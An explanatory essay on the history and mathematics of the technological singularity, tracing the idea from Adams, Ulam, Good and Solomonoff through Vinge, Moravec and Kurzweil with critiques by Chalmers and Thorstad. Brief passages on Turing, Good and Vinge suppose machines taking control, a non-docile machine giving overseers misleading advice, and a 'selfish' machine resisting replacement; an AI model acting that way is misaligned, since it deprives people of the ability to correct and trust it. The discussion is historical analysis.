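# The technological singularity: how the idea spread from mathematicians to online communities, and what it leads its adherents to expect

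## What do people mean by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world too fast, or too strangely, for people to foresee what follows. Most versions of the idea start from artificial intelligence (AI). Human brains limit the pace of progress while people design the machines, and that limit would disappear if machines became better designers than people. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the term to a 1983 article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He also notes a related use in a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, which Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

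Writers have since stretched the term to cover very different events. Anders Sandberg collected nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). In one, progress becomes infinite. Another comes from the Extropians, a libertarian group of the late 1980s and 1990s who wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In their version, the singularity is the moment when progress is fastest and begins to slow down. People arguing about whether the singularity is coming may therefore have different events in mind.

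### The mathematics behind the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because its value grows to infinity. Exponential growth, the kind most people associate with computers, has no such point.

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size: dx/dt = kx. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and so doubles about every 70 years. The solution is x = x0·e^(kt), where x0 is the starting size. With x0 = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, x doubles roughly every seven years. It reaches about 22,000 after a century and has 44 digits after a thousand years, but it is finite at every date.

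If the rate of growth is instead proportional to the square of the size, then dx/dt = kx². Doubling x now quadruples the growth rate, whereas before it only doubled the rate. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x0 − 1/x = kt, so x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x0), which is ten years with the same numbers as before.

| Year | Growth proportional to size | Growth proportional to size squared |
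|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |

In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit within the decade. After year ten the formula gives negative numbers, which suggests that it no longer describes anything.

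The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth proportional to the size raised to any power above one, not just the square, reaches infinity in a finite time. A power of 1.01 would be enough, although with the numbers above it would take a thousand years.

Felten thought that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment under the post that world population had done so, with its annual growth rate rising from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. The long historical record supports Christiano. Sandberg gives the standard explanation, a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its square.

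But population stopped following the curve. *Singularity as phase transition*, a 2011 essay on such blow-ups, notes that falling fertility was breaking the trend long before 2026, the year the trend pointed to. A blow-up curve can fit the data for a very long time and then fail because the equation leaves something out.

### Four years to infinity

The best-known argument for a blow-up in computing follows the same pattern as the right-hand column of the table. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute to work on advanced AI, gave it in a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity". He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the researchers who design computers, and that AIs as able as those researchers then take over the job, running on the machines they design. The AIs' first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so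 the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... approaches 4 but never passes it, so computing speed would become infinite four years after AI matches human ability. Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

Yudkowsky also used it in an argument on the Extropians' mailing list that November. Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, had pointed out that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that smarter beings would still take longer to make it. Yudkowsky replied that extra smartness wasn't needed, because repeated doublings of speed would be enough for any task, however hard it became. On 17 November 1996, Hanson answered that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years,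 meaning years as the sped-up researchers experience them.

Hanson's second point identifies the weakness in the argument. Chip speeds doubled on a regular schedule (Moore's Law) while researchers, factories, suppliers and investors all moved at human speed. For the series to run, either thinking time alone must set the schedule, or everything else must speed up in step. The trend must also continue without end. Ord adds that chipmakers have needed more and more labour and capital to sustain Moore's Law, and that there are practical limits on how quickly anyone can release a new generation of chips.

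Yudkowsky later accepted much of this. His 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* revisits the scenario, in which the whole economy runs on its own chips and robots keep pace, and calls it "not the tiniest bit realistic". He kept it as an illustration of feedback. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would hardly change chip progress, because computers are not what limits them. But if the engineers themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast.

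In Ord's more general argument, AI improves in rounds, because a company has to design and train a system before that system can help with the next one. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements have a finite total, however large each one is. A real blow-up to infinity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds themselves must shrink towards zero, as in the halving series. If they shrink fast enough, even a small fixed gain per round is sufficient. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, so the default in his analysis is growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense.

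Sandberg writes that few if any people find a literal singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in one. Felten is right that the singularity cannot be literal, but this doesn't contradict what most believers expect. Chalmers argues that physics rules out unlimited speed and intelligence, but that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. Growth that levelled off after a thousandfold increase would not be a mathematical singularity, but it would still change the world profoundly.

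### Three schools

*Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) distinguishes three theses that people call the singularity, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil's thesis is *accelerating change*. Technology helps to build more technology, so change speeds up, though people expect the future to bring only about as much change as the past did. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil estimated that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate when he was writing. The strong claim is that technological progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive, including AI.

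Vinge's thesis is called the *event horizon*, after the boundary of a black hole, from which no light escapes. It holds that human minds have produced all progress so far, and that a world with greater minds in it would differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about such a world, because you would have to be as smart as its inhabitants to know what they would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose next move you could predict only if you played at its level. But even a weak player who can't guess a single move can safely bet on who will win.

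The idea of an *intelligence explosion* goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway rise in intelligence. The core claim is that whatever makes minds smarter also makes them better at making minds smarter. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises far past the human level before reaching any physical limit.

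Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's Law to 2099 to predict what computers will do then. If superhuman minds arrive before that date, the strong event horizon claim implies that such a prediction is impossible. The strong intelligence explosion claim implies that computers would reach the predicted level long before 2099, because those minds would improve chips faster than humans did.

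Yudkowsky, for example, accepts the intelligence explosion but rejects other singularity theses. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he wrote of Moore's Law, "I think it's a red herring", and said it can't be used to predict when AI will arrive, so arguments against Kurzweil's charts don't refute his position. He also doesn't accept a total event horizon. On his website he argues that a mind able to rewrite itself will tend to keep its original goals, which is a prediction about what lies beyond the supposed horizon.

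Speakers also differ in which thesis they mean. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and described it as one long exponential without a decisive tipping point. His statement fits accelerating change and does not claim that Good's intelligence explosion has happened. On LessWrong, an online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, the word mostly refers to the intelligence explosion, according to the site's wiki. Chalmers also treats this as the word's core meaning.

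### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Arguments about dates use a few more terms, and people define some of them loosely.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it. Ord describes a common feeling that AGI would need to perform roughly as well as humans on most of the abilities that researchers measure, but also cites François Chollet, who disagrees and defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. A system that had learned the contents of the whole internet might meet the common standard but not Chollet's.

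*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. By Chalmers's measure, it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses a separate term for AI that is merely smarter than any human, because the step from there to superintelligence needs its own argument, since the feedback might die out.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building better AI systems, which are in turn better at that work. Ord uses the term broadly, for anything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, whether or not an explosion follows. In that sense it has already begun, and you learn little from hearing that a company is "doing recursive self-improvement" unless you know how much of the work the AI does and how large the gains are. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes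 loops in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because each round only requires training a new model, whereas producing more chips can require building new factories.

A *timeline* is a person's forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Ideally it assigns a probability to each year, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In 2010 Chalmers gave a rough distribution, saying that human-level AI would be a surprise within three decades but was more likely than not before 2100. Forecasters also differ in the level of AI they have in mind. Chalmers's paper lists four earlier forecasts in one sentence, but Good's was for an ultraintelligent machine, Vinge's for greater-than-human intelligence, Yudkowsky's for a singularity and Kurzweil's for human-level AI. Their dates therefore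 shouldn't be compared as if they were guesses about the same event.

### Who counts as an adherent

An adherent is anyone who expects AI to transform the world within their own lifetime and lets that expectation guide their actions, whether in hope or in fear. Chalmers was at most a borderline case in 2010. He thought the argument for an intelligence explosion deserved serious work, but he was content to defend it on a scale of centuries. An engineer who would bet on AGI by 2030 but saves for a pension and chooses jobs exactly as before is not an adherent, because the forecast doesn't guide their actions.

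The definition leaves open whether the transformation would be good. Chalmers lists possible benefits, including a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, and possible dangers, including the end of the human race. Both depend on machines becoming far more capable than people. Hopeful adherents focus mainly on the benefits, and the accelerationists among them want AI developed as fast as possible. Many fearful adherents, who focus mainly on the dangers, want its development slowed.

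These camps belong together because they all expect the change to come. They dispute bitterly over how good or bad it would be and what to do about it, but a sceptic who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology disagrees with all of them. The same evidence also counts for or against them all: if AI stalled for fifty years, neither the accelerationist's paradise nor the pessimist's catastrophe would arrive.

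People can also switch camps without giving up the forecast. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky put the singularity in 2021 and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." Laurel Papworth (2005) copied the essay's opening lines, including this remark, into *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. He later became one of the best-known advocates of stopping the development of superintelligence. He dropped the date and the argument from chip speeds, but still believes that machines will come to far surpass people.

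## What did the mathematicians who first stated the idea argue?

The idea that history is speeding up towards a limit is older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams wrote of a "law of acceleration" in a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904. Using coal as his measure, he estimated that the useful power the world got from it had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In a 1909 essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", he calculated an end point by assuming that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and then a phase of about four, which would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the limit would come in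 about 2025.

The rule is obviously flawed because its answer depends on the unit of time. If the mechanical phase is counted as 3,600 months, the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years. Repeated square roots also shrink towards one rather than zero, so with years as the unit, later phases would settle at about a year each and go on forever, unlike the halving series in Yudkowsky's argument. Still, Adams had a measured trend and a date, as many later forecasters would, though his forecast did not involve thinking machines.

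In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes this at the start of its account of machine takeover. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from the same year, in which Turing considered switching off the power at strategic moments to keep the machines subservient. Even if that worked, he thought, people would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing expected machines to learn and improve, but neither remark includes the step that later made the argument famous, in which machines design better machines.

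The word "singularity" comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, his friend of 25 years. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam gives the idea only one sentence in a long article. He uses quotation marks for the sentence before it, in which von Neumann worries that curiosity about science may one day cease, but not for this one, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. In a letter sent with the first draft, Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the article in haste to meet a deadline.

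In mathematics, a function behaves more erratically near an "essential singularity" than a growth curve does as it heads to infinity. The function 1/x grows in size without bound as x approaches zero. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. One sentence is too little to show whether either man meant "essential" in this technical sense, which would suit a future nobody can foresee, or only as an ordinary adjective.

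### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good (1959) added the missing step in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, where he wrote that a good enough machine could start designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought this might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

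Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described the main problem as building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine like a human baby would be mostly a matter of money, and a little more would buy a "baby Newton". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. A footnote explains that by "explosive" he meant development far faster than any science had yet seen, which is a much weaker claim than growth to infinity. His guess for the date was 1978. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he presumed that the two would decide to join up, and he called this a possible route to world government.

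The paper that made the argument famous grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. It opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Much of what follows concerns the brain. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, proposes a theory of how groups of neurons work together, and expects the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The explosion itself takes only a few sentences:

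1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

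Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Nobody had built one by the end of the century. Chalmers reports Good's estimate as an unqualified prediction of such a machine by 2000, which makes Good sound surer than he was.

Steps 1 and 2 establish only that the machine is a better designer than any person, but step 3 requires it to design something better than itself. Chalmers closes the gap by pointing out that people designed the first machine, so if it can design a better machine than people can, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which is a better designer than the machine that made it. Each machine can therefore produce a better one, but the argument doesn't establish how much better. If the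 gains shrink quickly enough, they never amount to an explosion.

In 1962, Good wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace itself. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Chalmers ends his quotation just before the proviso in step 5, and so does History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Without the proviso, the passage reads as a promise that people can stop inventing, but Good made this conditional on the machine's good behaviour. The condition is awkward because he hoped to learn from the machine how to control it. A machine that wasn't docile could give bad advice, and its owners, being less intelligent, might not notice. Good's 1959 remark about giving machines the aim of serving people at least puts that work before the explosion,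 when people could still do it.

### What if each improvement is harder than the last?

The main objection to Good is that progress may run into diminishing returns. An editor raised an early version of it in a signed note alongside Good's 1962 essay. Some problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. Good himself wondered in a footnote whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, like a business that has grown too large, though he found other explanations more plausible. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", though he considered it more likely than not that there was none. If there was one, he thought, an explosion in science would have to come from specially bred human geniuses.

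The philosopher David Thorstad later supported this objection with data in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. In computer chips, the progress produced by a given amount of research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline because it comes from the problems, not the people working on them.

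To see where this objection bites, it helps to have the argument in Chalmers's more careful form. His version has three premises:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
- If there is, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. For the first, he argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence. Whether the second step follows depends on the method used for the first. He points out that better sex does not produce more intelligent babies, and a more exact copy of a brain is not a smarter brain. But people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm once they have it.

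The third premise is Good's argument. It rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that at every level, a machine that is, say, 10% more intelligent is also about 10% better at designing intelligent machines. He says that perhaps the most promising way to oppose the argument is to claim that this thesis fails. In his example of such a failure, a 10% gain in one generation of machines brings only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that pattern with steady gains and with a gentler decline, with the starting level set to 1.

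| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | about 13,800 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... (halving every time) | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With steady gains, the machines pass a hundred times the starting level in the 49th generation. With halving gains, they never get more than about 21% above that level. In the middle row, they keep improving but take more than 600 generations to double. All three rows fit the claim that every machine designs a better one, but only the top row looks like an explosion.

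Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, and only for as many steps as superintelligence requires, perhaps fewer than a hundred. At each step, an AI of that kind has to be able to produce a successor of the same kind that is better by a fixed proportion. The quantity that grows could be something other than intelligence, such as programming ability, as long as better programmers build still better programmers and the abilities we care about rise along with it.

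He also argues that the gains are likely to continue undiminished, because small differences in design ability can make a huge difference to the result. Turing helped to invent the computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but were much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that intelligence made the difference.

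Thorstad is right about the example, because one case from the 1930s or 1940s can't tell us what happens in the fiftieth generation. But the restricted thesis survives, and a sceptic now has to show more than that ideas get harder to find. They have to get harder so fast that smarter or more numerous researchers can't keep up, and this has to happen before the machines reach superintelligence. Good didn't know how these rates compare, so he wasn't justified in writing "unquestionably".

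### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) tried to quantify the idea. He set out a series of milestones, ending with a machine many times as capable as all the world's computer scientists. He thought the biggest obstacle was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, and he expected such a theory in one to 50 years. After that, machines with roughly human ability in several fields might take as little as another decade.

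He used two equations for the last stage. In them, *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, a constant budget *R* buys new artificial researchers, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of constant size would halve the price every four years, which was the trend at the time. Together the equations give

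dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes the community become infinite in a finite time, as growth proportional to size squared does. Solomonoff counted from the point when 10,000 machines, each matching a human brain, would cost $100 million. He guessed this was forty years away, in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 years. Ten times the money would shorten the wait to 4.6 years, and a tenth would lengthen it to 21.5. The budget affects the wait surprisingly little because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

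He didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. His also depended on prices continuing to fall, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. But he thought at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely. To convey this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

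The second equation assumes that every halving of the price takes the same amount of research, but Thorstad's chip data contradict this. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, there were about 21 doublings, and an eighteen-fold fall in productivity means that each took roughly 14% more research than the one before. That is a serious burden with human researchers, because someone has to train and pay 14% more of them each time. In Solomonoff's model, though, each doubling also halves the price of a researcher, so the same budget buys new ones twice as fast, and the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Even if the second equation includes the extra difficulty, *c* still reaches infinity in a finite time unless each doubling takes at least twice as much research as the last.

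Bottlenecks are a bigger problem for the model than new ideas becoming harder to find. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster but the remaining tenth can't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Making chips also requires mines, power stations and factories, but Solomonoff's equations include only money and researchers. Hanson made much the same objection to the 1996 version of the argument.

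### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He thought that if people ever created an intelligence equal to their own, things would soon be very different. New ideas would no longer come from humans, so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He made this argument in a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, where he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole.

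Ten years later he gave a fuller account at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, names four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
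- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge was more confident because there were several routes to the singularity. But by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall there would delay all three, which weakens this reason for confidence. He thought that improving people with computers was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Progress on the internet was the fastest of all, and he suggested that it might bring about the singularity first.

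Vinge expected the same runaway as Good once greater intelligence drives progress, by whichever route. He argued that animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such trials much faster than we do would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. But he did not believe that a machine that intelligent would be docile, as Good had imagined, and wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

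Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity. If it can happen, he thought, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, which would give up the advantage while its rivals went ahead. It is less convincing against a ban that all the rivals agree on and can check, because nobody would then gain by breaking it, and Vinge gives no separate reason why such an agreement must fail. Chalmers is more cautious. He counts deliberate prevention, disasters and lack of motivation among the "defeaters", and claims only that superintelligence will come if no defeater prevents it.

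Vinge's certainty was conditional, however, because he thought machines might never become intelligent enough. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the machines of the day short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Progress would end, though people would probably see the period as a golden age.

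In a talk, Vinge (2005) added further symptoms that would count against a coming singularity. Large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would stop keeping up with Moore's Law, and software would improve only with the *logarithm* of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in power would bring the same small gain. He imagined programmers of the far future digging through thousands of years of old code. Few of the idea's other supporters have been as specific about what would count against it. Vinge called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely non-catastrophic future.

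The journalist Charles Platt had told Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He was more cautious about software, which he thought would probably take many false starts and so would not be ready until after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

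### Finding the ancestors afterwards

These authors drew on one another in places, but they did not form a school that passed the idea from one member to the next. Good's 1962 essay begins with Turing's paper on whether a computer can think, and Vinge's 1993 paper quotes Good at length. But Vinge coined his phrase before he looked for earlier versions of the idea. In the 2001 interview he said that the NASA paper was where he "tried to look at precursors", and there he cited Ulam's sentence about von Neumann.

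Vinge noted in 1993 that von Neumann appeared to be "still thinking of normal progress" and not of superhuman minds, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Without them, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* ends with 30 annotated sources, which include Ulam, Good and much science fiction, but not Adams, Turing or Solomonoff. Vinge also asked his readers to help trace a rule he remembered hearing from Good in the 1960s, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Later, Chalmers added Solomonoff and a 1932 short story by John Campbell to the idea's history, and Muehlhauser's timeline placed Turing's 1951 remarks ahead of Good.

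Who belongs on the list depends on how the singularity is defined. Adams is missing from it, but he has a better claim than von Neumann if accelerating progress is enough, since he published a rule and a date half a century before Ulam wrote his one sentence. Neither man belongs if the definition requires greater-than-human intelligence.

The lineage of mathematicians that people cite as evidence for the singularity isn't independent confirmation, because later readers assembled it by searching for people who had said something similar, and the mathematicians they found had made different claims. Most of their contemporaries were unpersuaded or uninterested, and Chalmers reports that Good's paper went largely unappreciated at the time.

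### Why science fiction writers listened first

Good found it curious that people so seldom made this argument outside science fiction, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). The film director Stanley Kubrick consulted him on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which features a murderous computer, HAL.

For Vinge's fellow writers, the problem was practical. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to respect science, have to describe in detail what future technology will do. If machines will soon be smarter than people, a story set a few centuries ahead needs either characters the writer can't understand or a reason why nobody ever built such machines. In *Omni*, Vinge suggested a nuclear war in between, which would slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible. By 1993 he was describing an "opaque wall across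 the future". Writers had once been able to set stories about superhuman intelligence millions of years ahead, but now even travel between the planets seemed to lie beyond the wall. Economists and computer scientists could ignore the question throughout their careers because their work didn't require them to describe the distant future.

The word spread through science fiction within a decade. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog* that describes the singularity as a time when the effort to keep up with change will overwhelm people. In 1994 a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* mocked enthusiasts, describing their excitement as an illness and making fun of their belief that it was pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

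In 1993 Vinge asked how the idea would spread "across the human world view". He thought critics of machine intelligence would get good press for a while, since it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before hardware was as powerful as the brain. Later, he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, it had seemed easy to think of ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

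## How did Ray Kurzweil give the idea a date and a mass audience?

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been making such calculations since the early 1970s, when he tried to give a computer three-dimensional vision and found that his mainframe was far too slow. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, but Moravec thought it needed more computing power. Moravec's view made forecasting much easier, because the price of computing followed a regular trend, unlike theoretical breakthroughs.

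In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explains how he reached the estimate in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A computer needed about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain. Workstations in the mid-1980s performed about a million, ten million times too few. Moravec had earlier found that transistors became a hundred times cheaper every decade, and at that rate the gap would close in 35 years. He expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030.

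Hans Moravec had once hoped for much earlier dates. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build the necessary machine in about ten years. When no such effort came, he waited for cheaper computers. For his 1999 book *Robot* he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but the price of computing had also been falling faster than before, so he still expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain by about 2030.

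If computing prices fall a hundredfold per decade, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is off by a factor of ten moves the predicted date by only five years. But if something other than computer speed is holding AI back, the date could be wrong by any amount. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Hanson asked whether Moravec meant the typical researcher's computer. If so, Hanson pointed out, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

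### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, an inventor, concluded in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing, not because the engineers can't make them work, so he began to model how quickly technologies improve. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with machines matching human intelligence in the first half of the 21st century, and he found it hard to see any further. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life after that point. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used Vinge's word in the title and set the date at 2045. He kept that date in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

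The forecasts rest on what Kurzweil calls the *law of accelerating returns*. Any single method of computing improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, which makes an S-shaped curve. Engineers then switch to another method, which starts a new S-curve. Since the 1890 US census they have used five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Together, the five S-curves form one long exponential. Moore's Law describes only the last curve. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

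Kurzweil also plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but this curve bent upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

His explanation is a simple model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *N* the amount people spend on computing. Computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to all the computing that people buy:

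dW/dt = kNW

With constant spending, *W* grows exponentially. If spending starts at 1 and itself grows exponentially at a rate *r*, the solution is

W = W0·e^((k/r)(e^(rt) − 1))

Here the exponent itself grows exponentially, which fits the upward bend. (A slip in the solution in Kurzweil's essay makes the exponent grow only with the square of time.) *W* is still finite at every date. Solomonoff's model reaches infinity because cheaper computing enlarges the workforce, whereas spending in Kurzweil's model follows its own fixed schedule.

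Kurzweil's model makes the doubtful assumption that twice as much computing produces new knowledge about computers twice as fast. Thorstad's figures on chip research suggest that it doesn't, and Yudkowsky guessed that far better computers would hardly help Intel's engineers. The record of the 49 machines doesn't depend on the model. But without the model, Kurzweil's only reason to expect the next method to arrive on time is that new methods have done so four times before.

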